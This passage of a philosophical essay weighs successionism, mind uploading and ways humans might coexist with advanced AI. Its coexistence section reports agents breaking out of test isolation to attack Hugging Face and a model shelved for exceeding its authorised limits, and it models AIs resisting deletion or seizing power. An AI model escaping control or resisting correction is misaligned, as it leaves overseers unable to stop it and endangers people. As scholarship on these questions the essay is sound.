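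Suppose the aliens come unarmed, offer everyone a long and delightful life with alien companions, and charm everyone into choosing not to have children. This violates no one's rights, so Alexander's objection no longer applies. Williams could still object, because humanity ends. Shiller also proposes a voluntary and gradual extinction, so opponents who rely only on rights have no argument against it.

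### Preferring one's own kind

Nina Panickssery, in *Why I am not a successionist*, describes that kind of loyalty in more personal terms. She concedes that a definition of value that counts only biological humans would be hard to justify. But she objects to successionism because she prefers her own kind, just as she prefers her relatives to strangers with similar traits. She wouldn't sterilise or kill her family to replace them with smarter, kinder and happier people, and she thinks accepting successionism would mean denying this preference altogether.

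In the discussion below the post, she adds that it would be odd to tell other people to prefer her family to theirs. She hopes instead that people will agree that everyone may prefer their own, and will work together to stop humanity from ending. This makes her argument partly political, which strengthens it, because billions of people can share an interest in humanity's survival without agreeing on why it is good.

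One commenter replied that he also had a hardwired preference for hurting people who opposed him, and worked hard to suppress it. He was right that biology alone doesn't justify a preference. We also have to ask whether we endorse it on reflection and how it affects others. Most people endorse loving their children. It is less obvious that they should endorse a preference for all humans over all AI, because that preference could harm beings who can suffer.

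Panickssery accepts that humans might gradually become something else, provided that each generation comes from the previous one and approves of the next. She contrasts the evolution of humans from apes with a story in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat. The llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over, but they aren't the chimpanzees' descendants.

She even says it might be fine to upload her family and let them and their descendants live at great speed, if the uploads were faithful and their lives equally real. Her post defends preferring one's own kind and argues against replacement, but it tentatively allows a transition. She thinks that unless biology and evolution are bound to fail, the risk of mistakes is too high to seek a faster substitute for them.

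Another commenter suggested dividing the universe, giving everything within a billion light years to people who want ordinary human lives and the rest to enthusiasts for stranger futures. If the universe is that big, humans don't have to disappear to make room for others, so the scarcity that Shiller's argument depends on goes away. A third participant answered that ordinary people don't want to risk everything they care about to give the enthusiasts a chance at utopia. That risk seems to be the real obstacle, because the two groups would have to share one planet for a long time before either could send anyone a billion light years away.

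### Why successionist ideas spread

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit applies his theory to the people who build AI. Many of them know that AI could be catastrophic but also want to think of themselves as good, and successionism lets them believe that history is on their side. Its supporters can also draw on ideas people already respect, such as extending moral concern to groups that were once left out, or Moravec's picture of machines as our children.

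None of this shows that successionists are wrong, and Kulveit says he is setting aside whether their claims are true, although he thinks they are false and dangerous. A commenter objected that one could write a similar post about the AI safety movement, and that it is bad form to analyse opponents' psychology before answering their arguments. Likewise, evolution explains why Panickssery prefers her family, but that doesn't make her wrong.

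Kulveit puts his counter-arguments in a short appendix. He argues that people could become much wiser, individually and collectively, and that a wise humanity choosing successors after long reflection would be very different from one that drifted into being replaced. Most people want their children to inherit the future, so replacement would probably require force or trickery. And because we understand consciousness and value so poorly, we might destroy something important without knowing it was there. These arguments also apply to a hurried full transition, but much less to a few volunteers.

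Opponents of successionism have used a forest to illustrate how a description of what we love can leave out most of it. Someone offers to replace the trees with greener plastic ones and add more birdsong. You object that real trees grow, smell and have beetles in them, so he offers to add more of those things too. Each improvement matches your description, but you suspect that the description is missing most of what you love about the forest. A successionist can reply that this only shows that plastic trees are bad. Many present forests have been logged several times, and a restored one, with enormous trees and more kinds of animals, could be better by any forest lover's standards. This is a fair reply, but it shows that a replacement can be an improvement when we know the thing well enough to recognise what would make it better, and forests are much easier to know than minds.

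### Whether our lives depend on people who come later

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler asks you to imagine that you will live to a normal age, but an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after you die. In a second story, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, nobody dies early but humans have become infertile. He thinks most of us would be deeply distressed in both cases, and would lose interest in much of what we now do. We would struggle to see the point of starting a cancer research programme that would take 80 years. Scheffler suspects that even art and scholarship might seem less worthwhile.

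His reasoning, in outline, is:

1. We value many activities as part of something that other people will carry on after we die.
2. If nobody were going to come after us, we would lose much of our confidence that these activities were worthwhile.
3. So it matters to us now that people we will never meet should exist, and in some ways it matters more than our own survival.

Everyone already knows that they will die, and most people still plant trees and write books, so the comparison in the conclusion is less extravagant than it sounds. The second premise is a prediction about psychology that Scheffler has no experiment to support. Some people might respond to the infertility story by working less and spending more time with friends.

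If he is even partly right, though, his argument strengthens the person-affecting objection to gradual extinction, because it identifies the last few generations of humans as people who would be harmed. Shiller's argument requires that harm to be comparatively small, which it might not be if knowing they were the last made much of their work pointless.

Scheffler's argument opposes replacement by beings who don't care about what we started, but it is weaker against successors who do. Artificial beings who came after us could continue some human projects but not others. A mathematician might be delighted if they took up her unsolved problem. A man who had taught his granddaughter Welsh so that it would survive would get his wish only if they spoke it. A doctor working on childhood leukaemia would have no patients left.

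This argument is weakest against uploads, who could carry on their own projects for centuries. But Scheffler separately argues that limited time shapes the lives we value, because it forces us to choose, to take risks and to treat some things as urgent. If he is right, people who could never die would have a different kind of life from ours. This objection applies only to immortality, though, so uploads who found it persuasive could agree to live for a fixed number of years.

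### Valuing humanity for what it can become

The philosopher Toby Ord values humanity for a different reason than Williams does. In *The Precipice* (2020), as quoted in The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning*, he writes that he loves humanity "not because we are Homo sapiens, but because of our capacity to flourish". He thinks reaching our full potential would probably mean becoming something beyond present humanity. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years at about one in six, and thinks it would be terrible because it would cut off that future. A transition that led to greater flourishing could be part of the future he wants to protect.

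This avoids the charge of speciesism, but if the capacity to flourish is what counts, an artificial being that has more of it would seem to deserve at least as much love. Ord can say that he cares about *our* flourishing in particular, but he would then need to define "we" without relying on species. He might use descent or shared memory, and either would bring him closer to Panickssery's view.

In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres (2025) argues that this use of "we" misleads the public. Most people take "humanity" to mean *Homo sapiens*, but a writer who includes posthuman descendants can campaign against human extinction while looking forward to a future in which our species has died out. Torres calls this pro-extinctionism and applies the term to uploading as well as to replacement by AI.

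Torres is right that readers should ask what a writer means by "humanity" before they agree that its extinction must be prevented. But Torres describes people who want very different things as favouring human extinction. They include Altman, who hopes to go on living by having his mind uploaded, and the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who said he would sacrifice humanity if that were the only reliable way to get superintelligences that care about each other and have fun. Torres doubts that an upload would be the same person. If that is correct, Altman is mistaken about how to survive, but that doesn't mean he favours extinction.

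### What each future would keep

The arguments so far are about different losses, so the table separates five things people may want to preserve. It assumes that uploads are conscious.

| | Full transition | Partial transition | Replacement | Coexistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living persons | Kept, if people survive uploading | Kept for those who stay biological, and for the rest if people survive uploading | Lost | Kept |
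| Memory and culture | Kept | Kept | Kept only as far as the AI systems take them up | Kept |
| Biological descent | Ends, although every first upload comes from a human brain | Continues among those who stay biological | Ends | Kept |
| Human bodies | Lost, apart from simulations and robots | Kept by those who stay biological | Lost | Kept |
| The chance of new human children | Uncertain | Kept | Lost | Kept |

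If people can survive uploading, as optimists believe, an upload civilisation would keep them alive. It would preserve memory and culture even if they can't, because faithful copies would still know the songs, tell the family stories and miss their grandparents. An AI could store the same songs, but storing them is different from having learned them from your mother. For anyone who values humanity mainly as a community with a history, this is a large advantage of uploading over replacement by AI.

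The unbroken line of biological descent, which some people value, would stop with the last person born. Later uploads could still trace their origins to a particular human brain.

Simulations could reproduce much of what bodies do for us, since an upload could taste soup or feel tired after a walk. Whether that is enough depends partly on why limits matter. Leon Kass, a conservative critic of biotechnology discussed in The American Scholar, thinks human dignity depends on striving against limits that we didn't choose. An upload who stays tired when it could switch tiredness off has chosen that limit. Kass's trust in our instinctive disgust at changes to human nature is much less persuasive, because many people once felt the same disgust at interracial marriage.

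Children would be the hardest part of biological humanity to replace. An upload civilisation could grow very quickly by copying its members, but a copy of a 40-year-old would have 40 years of memories and opinions. Such a society might have a trillion inhabitants and no children. To create a baby, engineers would have to simulate an infant's brain and let it develop, which would require knowing how brains grow as well as how they work. They could start by scanning a real infant, but that would be monstrous if the scan destroyed the brain. Uploads could perhaps combine features of two adult minds, but the result might be more like a new adult than a child.

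People could also freeze embryos before the last biological humans uploaded. With artificial wombs, and robots or simulated parents to raise the children, biological humanity could start again centuries later. Those children would grow up among people who had all given up biological life.

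## How biological humans could live alongside advanced AI

Coexistence would preserve living people, their bodies, their culture and the chance of new children, but only for as long as it lasted. Biological humans would have to share a world for centuries with systems that think faster than they do, copy themselves and don't need food. Someone who refuses to upload because the procedure might kill her would also need to weigh the risk of dying under coexistence.

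People might be safe beside advanced AI if they control it as a tool, if it looks after them as a guardian, or if, like a neighbour, it gains more by cooperating with them than by fighting them. A society could combine these arrangements.

### AI as a tool under human control

Under human control, AI systems do only what people with the authority to instruct them ask. People decide what to build and when to go to war, and they can correct an AI or switch it off. This works only if people notice when a system does something it shouldn't and can stop it in time. They also have to keep wanting control even when a company or army that lets its AI act alone would beat one that doesn't.

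Checking an AI's work gets harder as the AI gets faster. Suppose an AI agent takes 10,000 actions an hour and its human supervisor needs a minute to check each one. She can check 60 an hour, or 0.6%. Her employer could have a second AI check the rest, but then somebody has to know that the second AI is reliable and isn't covering for the first.

Events in 2026 showed that developers' control of AI was already imperfect. In July, OpenAI agents that the company had meant to isolate during a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had shelved the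 planned October release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it failed to stay reliably within its authorised limits in internal tests.

METR's investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them. None of this was a rebellion, and OpenAI could still hold a model back. But an off switch helps only if people know they should use it. According to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

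If humans keep advanced AI under control, the people who hold that control gain the most. If they answer to the public, everyone could share in the new medicines and the wealth. If they don't, obedient AI makes them more dangerous, because robots would carry out orders that soldiers sometimes refuse, such as firing on a crowd. The AI systems themselves gain nothing, which matters if any of them are conscious. People overseeing a superintelligence would be approving plans they couldn't follow, so control may be workable only if nobody builds one.

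### AI as a guardian

A guardian AI would make most of the important decisions for people's benefit. It might run the hospitals, prevent wars and stop anyone from building a dangerous rival, while people spent their time as they liked. Nobody would have to understand its reasoning, but its developers would have to give it the right aims and be confident that those aims would survive every upgrade. Everyone the guardian looked after could gain enormously. But if it had learned a slightly wrong idea of what is good for them, such as keeping them calm, people might have no way to correct it.

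People could also lose their influence without any AI seeking power. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because they need people. A government needs citizens to work, pay taxes, fill its army and accept its rule, and a company needs staff. As AI does more of this work more cheaply, institutions have less reason to do what people want.

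Suppose a government gets $90 of every $100 in revenue from people's wages and spending, and $10 from the AI industry. A general strike could cost it most of its income, so it has to listen. If the industry later supplies $95 of every $100, the same strike would cost the government at most $5 of every $100. Citizens would still have the legal right to strike, but the government would have enough revenue to wait until the strike ended.

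*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes how Kulveit and colleagues extend this to culture and politics. In their account, AI-generated material comes to dominate culture and may exploit people's weaknesses, while an efficient state run by AI leaves voters with little to decide. Each loss makes the others harder to reverse, because people who have lost their economic role would have to appeal to politicians who no longer depend on them.

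*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares this future with states such as Venezuela and Saudi Arabia, which have earned much of their income from oil and so depended less on their citizens' work. The paper claims that most people in these countries live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia. Saudi citizens receive a lot from their government but can't vote it out. Life under a guardian would arguably be more like theirs, comfortable as long as the ruler stays generous. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and its citizens have kept both the oil money and the vote. This supports the paper's advice to tax the tokens (pieces of text) that AI models process, and to do so before governments lose their reason to look after people.

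### Whether people would really lose their influence

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online response, finds the economic part of the argument unconvincing because some people will still receive a large income from capital after wages have gone. That is true, but it adds that only a small fraction of humanity will be in this position. Ownership is also a legal claim, which has value only to the extent that courts and police enforce it. Human shareholders might end up formally approving decisions that AI managers had already made, much as the British king appoints the prime minister without choosing who governs.

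A loyal AI adviser could prevent many losses of power that nobody intended. For example, before a town handed its planning office to an AI, residents could ask their own AI advisers whether they would still be able to change the town's plans in ten years. Such advice is less useful against competition, because a firm that follows it and keeps its slower human managers may lose customers to a firm that replaces them.

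Redistribution could keep most people comfortable if governments kept it up. Countries with the same kind of economy can share its output very differently. In 2019, the United States, the United Kingdom and Finland had similar income inequality before taxes and benefits. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) gives their Gini coefficients as 0.505, 0.508 and 0.512, where 0 means that everyone has the same income and 1 means that one person has all of it. After taxes and benefits, the figures were 0.395, 0.366 and 0.273.

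Less reassuringly, elites in the same paper's model share just enough to prevent a revolt. The danger of revolt comes and goes, so people don't believe promises made in a crisis unless the elite builds them into institutions that are hard to undo, such as the vote and the welfare state. Bismarck introduced social insurance in Germany in the 1880s while banning the party whose supporters he hoped to win over. If AI soldiers removed the danger of revolt for good, elites would not need to make new bargains, and the old ones would depend on law, habit and conscience to survive. They might survive, since such institutions are meant to outlast the crisis that produced them.

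Jedlička objects that the story leaves out resistance. It includes feedback that makes the decline worse but none that slows it, such as people striking, organising or voting for a ban. Inventors can open a door, he says, borrowing a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, but people decide whether to walk through it. He thinks the worst disruption might even come before advanced AI does, because a society could break down over what people expect AI to do, just as a bank can fail because its customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money.

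The possibility of resistance is a good reason to doubt that human influence would decline smoothly and unopposed. It isn't much comfort, though, because a revolt or a war over AI would be a terrible way to preserve that influence, and resistance works best while the economy still needs the people resisting.

### AI systems as neighbours with rights

Humans might be able to live in peace with an AI even if its developers can neither control it completely nor give it exactly the aims they want. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes giving such systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as corporations already can. The purpose is to protect humans, so the argument doesn't depend on whether the AIs are conscious.

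Under current law, a company owns its AI and may delete or retrain it. If the AI's aims differ somewhat from the company's, the company is better off replacing it with a more obedient model, and the AI can pursue its aims only by preventing its replacement. Police and governments would side with the company, so the AI has reason to fear humans in general. Salib and Goldstein model this as a two-player game with made-up payoffs.

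| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| **Humans leave AIs alone** | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

An "attack" by humans includes deleting or retraining the AIs, and an attack by AIs means permanently removing humans from power. In peace, the two sides split a payoff of 6,000 equally. A one-sided attack destroys 1,000 and gives the attacker the remaining 5,000, while an all-out war destroys 4,000 and leaves each side with 1,000. Each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, because it gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other is peaceful and 1,000 instead of 0 if the other attacks. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although both could have had 3,000.

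Threatening to punish the AIs wouldn't change their choice if they already expected to be deleted. A law against deleting them wouldn't reliably help either. Suppose humans kept the AIs running but made them work for human purposes. The AIs would need a payoff of more than 1,000 to prefer obedience to war, and humans would need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the AIs alone, in which case the AIs would attack. With 5,000 to divide, humans could take 3,500 and the AIs 1,500. But if a one-sided victory left only 3,999 to divide, no split would satisfy both. The AIs would also doubt that the law would last, because everything it gave them would come out of humans' share.

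Trade can make both humans and AIs better off. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. If each side gains 3 from every deal, after 1,667 deals each has 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking. Courts can enforce a contract for a vaccine, but they couldn't enforce a single treaty not to fight, because a side that broke it successfully would leave no court to complain to. Property rights matter too, because there is little reason to trade for things that others can simply take. Salib and Goldstein give the example of the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized so many merchants' assets that foreigners became reluctant to do business with Portugal.

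### How stable the peace would be

Trade makes peace stable, but war remains stable too, because an AI that expects humans to attack still gets 1,000 by fighting and nothing by trading. Suppose lasting trade would be worth 6,000 to each side, and let p be the AI's estimate of the chance that humans will keep the peace. The expected value of trading is 6,000p, and that of attacking is 5,000p + 1,000(1 − p), so trading is better only if p is above one-half. If trade were worth 10,000, p would only have to be above one-sixth. Legal rights would therefore help partly by giving each side a reason to expect peace from the other.

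Salib and Goldstein also leave out impatience, and say that including it would generally just mean more deals were needed. But sometimes no number of deals would be enough. If each deal is worth 0.1% less than the one before, because the future is uncertain, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, so attacking for 5,000 is better. If each is worth 0.01% less, the series is worth 30,000, and peace is better. Peace is therefore easier to keep when deals are frequent and neither side expects the other to disappear soon.

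Some evidence suggests that commerce makes people more peaceful. Salib and Goldstein cite findings that Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and that Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares in an experiment became more likely to vote for peace. But in these cases each side could hurt the other, and both needed people. Salib and Goldstein's model is mainly about AI of roughly human ability. A superintelligence that could win a war while losing almost nothing would face different incentives, and humans might have nothing to offer it that was worth waiting for.

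Salib and Goldstein accept that long-term peace depends on human work staying valuable to AIs, because once the AIs had bought the land and computers they wanted, they would have no other reason to trade with humans. They hope human work will stay valuable because of comparative advantage. Suppose an AI can earn $1,000 in an hour of research, or spend that hour on bookkeeping that would take a human ten hours. Doing the bookkeeping itself would lose it $1,000 of research income, so it gains by hiring a human for anything below $100 an hour, even though the AI is ten times as fast.

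Humans could earn a useful wage by trading with AIs only while a shortage of something, probably computing power, kept AIs from making enough copies of themselves to do all the work. If a copy costs $1 an hour to run and does bookkeeping ten times as fast as a human, the human's work is worth at most 10 cents an hour. And if both sides could foresee their last worthwhile trade, the AI would have a reason to attack before it.

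AIs could take over peacefully and legally. Suppose they begin with 1% of the world's wealth, and their wealth grows by 20% a year while humans' grows by 5%. After 35 years, they would own more than half. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a kind of corporation for AI agents, considers the objection that this would hasten the loss of human influence. It argues that the profits of automation will go to somebody in any case, and that governments can tax them and help the people who lose their jobs. It says other losses of influence will need political remedies. That seems right, but wealthy AIs might also influence politics.

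### Making AI safe and treating it well

If AI systems can suffer, any of these arrangements could be safe for humans but terrible for the AI. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) argue that the usual ways of making an AI safe would seriously wrong the AI if it had interests that mattered morally.

In one thought experiment, a company makes an emulation called Emma from thousands of people's brain scans. The engineers need to know what she would do with real power, so they repeatedly trick her into believing she has escaped. When she makes a choice they dislike, they erase her memory, adjust her mind and try again. They make her feel fear or anxiety whenever she has an unwelcome thought, until she stops having it. For office work, they find she is most productive when she thinks she has just come back from a holiday, so they keep returning her to that state.

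Bradley and Saad list ten ways in which making an AI safe could wrong it if its interests matter morally, among them deception, brainwashing and the infliction of suffering. They think developers should delay such systems until they can make them safe without mistreating them, rather than release them untested. Developers could instead build only AIs whose interests don't matter morally, but Bradley and Saad doubt that this option is realistic or will last.

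The conflict is worst for control, which would require this kind of treatment for as long as the AI existed, but it also arises for neighbours. Rights granted only on release would come too late for Emma. If an AI got them earlier, the right to sue for deliberate harm could rule out much of the testing that would show whether it was safe to live beside. A partial answer would be to use the least harmful tests and tell the AI afterwards what had happened and why. But some tests work only if the AI doesn't know about them, and an AI that learned it had been in a hundred false escapes might doubt that the real world was real.

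### Beings who gain more from the same resources

Good treatment could become very expensive for humans. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. They give many reasons to think that designers could create such beings:

- **Cheap living.** If the energy that sustains a human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, it would provide 120 months of life instead of one.
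- **Speed.** A mind that runs fast fits more experience into each year.
- **Pleasure.** A burn can end an animal's chance of having offspring within moments, while no single meal improves that chance nearly as much. Evolution may therefore have made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures, and designers needn't copy that.
- **Easy wishes.** If a good life means getting what you want, a mind could want something that is already true, such as that there are at least fourteen stars.

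Easily satisfied wishes are the least convincing of these routes, because many people would deny that a mind with such wishes has a good life. But only one of the routes has to work for a super-beneficiary to exist.

On the total view, once such beings exist, humans should give them everything and die out, unless humans are useful to them. Most people reject that, but Shulman and Bostrom show that more ordinary principles also cause problems. Suppose a country spends $100 billion a year on an equal basic income for its 10 million people, who get $10,000 each. If 990 million digital minds join them, everyone gets $100. The digital minds might be able to live on that, but the humans couldn't. If everyone had an equal vote, the digital minds would also make up 99% of the electorate.

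*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* points out that the argument seems to conflate the claim that one being might gain more from a resource than any human could with the claim that a great many beings might each gain an ordinary amount. Some people think small benefits to many can't outweigh a large loss to one. For them, no number of people enjoying a lollipop could justify letting someone starve. They can reject a claim that rests on numbers alone, but that won't help them much here, because each digital mind may stand to lose its life.

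### A small share of a much larger world

Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise between giving all resources to humans and giving them all to super-beneficiaries, in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%. For someone who wants the largest total of well-being, this is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. For humans, it could be more than 90% as good as having everything themselves, because digital minds might make the world so rich that even a tiny share would be vast.

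The share of resources humans need depends on how much total resources grow. If they grow a thousandfold, a 1% share would be ten times what humans have today (1,000 × 0.01 = 10), while a 0.01% share would be only a tenth.

| Growth in total resources | Humans keep 1% | Humans keep 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| None | One-hundredth of what they have now | One ten-thousandth |
| 1,000-fold | 10 times what they have now | One-tenth |
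| 1,000,000-fold | 10,000 times | 100 times |

A fixed percentage would therefore be a disaster if it applied from the start. A safer rule would let humans keep what they already have and add 1% of everything new, giving them about 11 times today's resources after thousandfold growth. The gain per person also depends on the size of the human population. If there were ten times as many people, a 1% share of the total after the same growth would leave each of them no richer than now.

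Even someone who wants the largest total happiness has reason to accept a deal that gives digital minds 99% of resources and humans 1%. That 1% could support an enormous number of happy digital minds, but she can't be sure of getting it by refusing. If the alternative is a struggle that each side has an even chance of winning, she can expect only half of the resources on average. Humans have an even better reason to accept, because losing could mean extinction, while winning might add little to lives that would already be rich under the deal.

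People also care which resources they get. A farmer might prefer her own valley to a thousand asteroids. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so beings who could work anywhere in the solar system would give up very little by leaving Earth to us. As with the proposal to divide the universe, the hard part would be sharing Earth until they could work elsewhere.

### What would enforce the share for centuries

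Humans couldn't defend 1% of the world by force against the owners of the other 99%, but they could threaten to destroy resources those owners valued. Salib and Goldstein mention a "dead hand" system that would do this if AIs seized power. It might deter an attack, but an accident could set it off, and a more intelligent opponent would have centuries to find a way to disable it.

Property law might protect humans if there were many AIs with different aims. An AI of moderate wealth might not want the richest AIs to take humans' property, because its own could be taken next. The same shared interest helps protect property in human societies, where small shopkeepers and billionaires both rely on the police to deal with thieves. This protection fails if AIs can agree to respect each other's property but not humans', as settlers have often respected each other's land while taking the land of the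 people already living there.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of contented digital minds who want to keep the arrangement and build the same wish into their successors. But if each generation had a 99.9% chance of passing that wish on intact, it would have only about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 generations, which might pass quickly for digital minds. The minds would therefore need to check and repair one another as well as copy themselves.

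It may also seem wrong to design people who will approve of your privileges. Many parents would object to genetic changes that made children loyal to the old. Shulman and Bostrom answer that an AI has no natural preferences to respect. Its programmers have to give it some, so they may as well choose ones with good results. Shulman and Bostrom also think designers could spare an AI the inner conflict that a human might feel over implanted loyalty. Their argument is persuasive for a mild wish to leave humans their share, but much less so for a mind built to enjoy servitude.

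Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman recommend judging limits on digital minds by asking whether we would accept the same rule for ourselves. If people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, we would probably limit how many they could have. If a candidate could make a million copies of herself before an election, we would probably make the copies share her vote. Similar limits on digital minds therefore needn't be prejudice. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Bostrom and Shulman add that current human norms won't always suit beings so different from us.

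They compare protected humans with the elderly, the white rhinoceros and the British royal family, all of whom receive expensive support that others could use. These examples suggest that a more powerful group may tolerate supporting a weaker one. But the Bolsheviks killed Russia's royal family, and poachers have nearly wiped out the northern white rhinoceros. Any guarantee that depends on the more powerful group is partly a guardian arrangement, even if the constitution calls it something else.

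### Coexistence compared with a transition

The table compares coexistence with a full transition, in which everyone uploads.

| | Coexistence | Full transition |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | Nobody has to risk uploading, but people still die of age and disease unless medicine prevents it, and hostile AI could kill everyone | People survive only if uploads are conscious and continue the same lives; hostile AI could still delete them |
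| Influence | Depends on control, on a guardian's goodwill, or on having something to trade | Uploads can copy and improve themselves, but faithful ones would probably still be slower and costlier than AI |
| Welfare | Could be very good with better medicine and a small share of a much richer world | Could be better still, or far worse if a cruel host controls the computer |
| Reversibility | People can upload later, as long as they keep the power to choose | Nobody can undo a destructive scan |

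The clearest advantage of coexistence is that it can be reversed. A society that waits can learn more about consciousness and still upload later. That advantage shrinks if humans hand their power to AI in the meantime, since the AI might never give it back. People would also die during the wait. About 60 million people die each year, and a later chance to upload wouldn't help those whom medicine can't save.

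Becoming digital would add the risk that humanity doesn't survive uploading, and would reduce the risk from hostile AI only if uploads could defend themselves better than biological people can. Uploads could keep backups far from Earth. But they would live on computers, which hostile AI might break into, and they would need the same chips and electricity that AI uses. Biological humans at least need some things, such as food, that AI has no use for.

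Uploading would do more for people's influence than for anything else, though less than its advocates hope. Uploads would still have to control, trust or trade with AI that was never human, as biological humans would. Contracts might serve them no better than they serve biological humans, since an AI that could copy itself cheaply would have little reason to hire an upload. Uploading would therefore change people's position without solving the problem of coexistence. If only some people uploaded, those who stayed biological would need to agree terms with both the uploads and the AI, and the uploads might well side with the AI in a dispute over electricity.

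## Consent, pressure and the people who decline

A dying woman who uploads makes a choice about her own life. A decision to upload everybody would end biological humanity, and would affect people who refuse, children too young to choose, and people who would otherwise have been born later. It is much less clear who has the right to make that decision.

Annas, Andrews and Isasi, three specialists in health law, considered a similar question about cloning and inheritable genetic changes in *Protecting the Endangered Human* (2002). They feared these techniques would create a new species, and argued that no scientist or company has the moral warrant to redesign humans. Only a democratic body representing everyone should decide to do it, they wrote, and the United Nations was the only current candidate. But the General Assembly represents governments, some of them unelected, and India and Tuvalu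 each have one vote. A worldwide vote of individuals would be fairer, but it would still need a rule for how many votes are enough.

### Individual choice, majority vote and near-unanimity

| Rule | People who refuse | Children | People not yet born |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each adult chooses | Nobody can upload them, but other people's choices may take away the life they wanted to keep | They wait until they are adults, or their parents choose for them | They have no say, and there may be no biological parents left to have them |
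| A majority chooses for everyone | They may have to undergo a procedure that they think will kill them | They have to accept the result of a vote they couldn't take part in | One vote can end biological births |
| Nearly everyone must agree | A small group can block a change for everybody | They stay biological while enough adults object | Biological births continue while enough adults object |

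Majority rule works tolerably well for taxes because the losers survive and may win the next vote. People who lose a vote on compulsory uploading may not survive to vote again. In the 2020 survey, 54% of philosophers called uploading death, so a vote to upload everyone would force many people into what they regard as being killed. Banning all uploading would also be harsh if it stopped a dying man from taking a chance that endangered nobody else.

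If changing the law on uploading required 95% support, 400 million people could block a change, so the choice of starting law would largely decide the outcome. If uploading were legal at the start, a small minority of supporters could keep it legal, and each person could choose whether to upload. If it were illegal at the start, a small minority of opponents could deny it to everyone else forever.

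It seems better to use different rules for different decisions. No adult should be uploaded without her consent, however other people vote. An ordinary majority could license uploading companies and set safety standards, since a later majority could change them. Near-unanimity makes most sense for steps that would end biological humanity for good, such as closing the last maternity hospitals.

None of these rules quite fits children. Parents may consent to a dangerous operation for a sick child, but a healthy eight-year-old loses little by waiting ten years to choose for herself whether to upload. Waiting would be harder if both her parents had uploaded and she could see them only on a screen or as robots, which is a reason for parents to wait too. The parents of a dying child couldn't wait, and it would be hard to justify refusing them.

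People who don't exist yet can't consent to anything, and on a person-affecting view it harms nobody if they are never born. But any children born to people who decline will live under the terms their parents accepted. If a community sold its land in exchange for one comfortable lifetime, its grandchildren would lose their inheritance.

Once uploading had begun, people might also disagree about who could vote. The median expert in *Futures with Digital Minds* guessed that 60% of citizens would believe digital minds exist ten years after the first one appeared. If that is right, the other 40% might think an uploaded person's vote came from a program without a mind.

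### How free choices could produce an outcome nobody wants

Leaving the decision to individuals looks safest, because nobody has to upload. But suppose everyone ranks the possible outcomes in the same way, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst):

| | Everyone else stays biological | Everyone else uploads |
|---|---|---|
| **You stay** | 3 (all stay) | 1 (you alone stay) |
| **You upload** | 4 (you alone upload) | 2 (all upload) |

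If the others stay, uploading gets you 4 instead of 3, perhaps because you can outwork your colleagues and still visit a world full of people and gardens. If the others upload, it gets you 2 instead of 1, because you avoid being left behind as the shops close for lack of customers. So everyone uploads and gets 2, although everyone would have got 3 if they had all stayed. Nobody was forced to upload, yet in a referendum everyone would have voted for all of them to stay. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like Salib and Goldstein's game between humans and AIs.

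Real people wouldn't all rank the outcomes alike, but a few enthusiasts could still set off a process that ends with everyone uploading. In a hypothetical village of 100 people, ten want to upload whatever happens. Another ten would rather stay, but will give in once ten people have gone. The next ten will give in once 20 have gone, the next once 30 have, and so on. All 100 end up uploading, even though 90 would have voted to keep the village as it was. If the third group had held out until 40 had gone, only 20 people would have uploaded. Small differences in how well holdouts can live might therefore determine whether the whole village uploads.

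Torres quotes Kurzweil as warning that people who don't upgrade "won't be around for very long to influence the debate". Whether that comes true depends largely on jobs, law and infrastructure, and governments can influence all three.

| | What would create the pressure | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Employers prefer workers they can speed up and copy | Holdouts have an income that doesn't depend on wages |
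| Law | Courts and markets run at digital speed, so biological people miss every deadline | Everyone has a right to deal with officials and firms at human speed |
| Infrastructure | Hospitals, farms and shops close as their customers leave | Uploads help to pay for services that only bodies need |

Infrastructure costs could push people to upload even if uploads never took anyone's job. Suppose a region's hospitals cost $2 billion a year to keep open, however many patients they have. Split among a million people, that is $2,000 each. If 90% of them upload and stop paying, the remaining 100,000 owe $20,000 each. Some will upload because they can't afford the bill, which raises it for everyone who stays.

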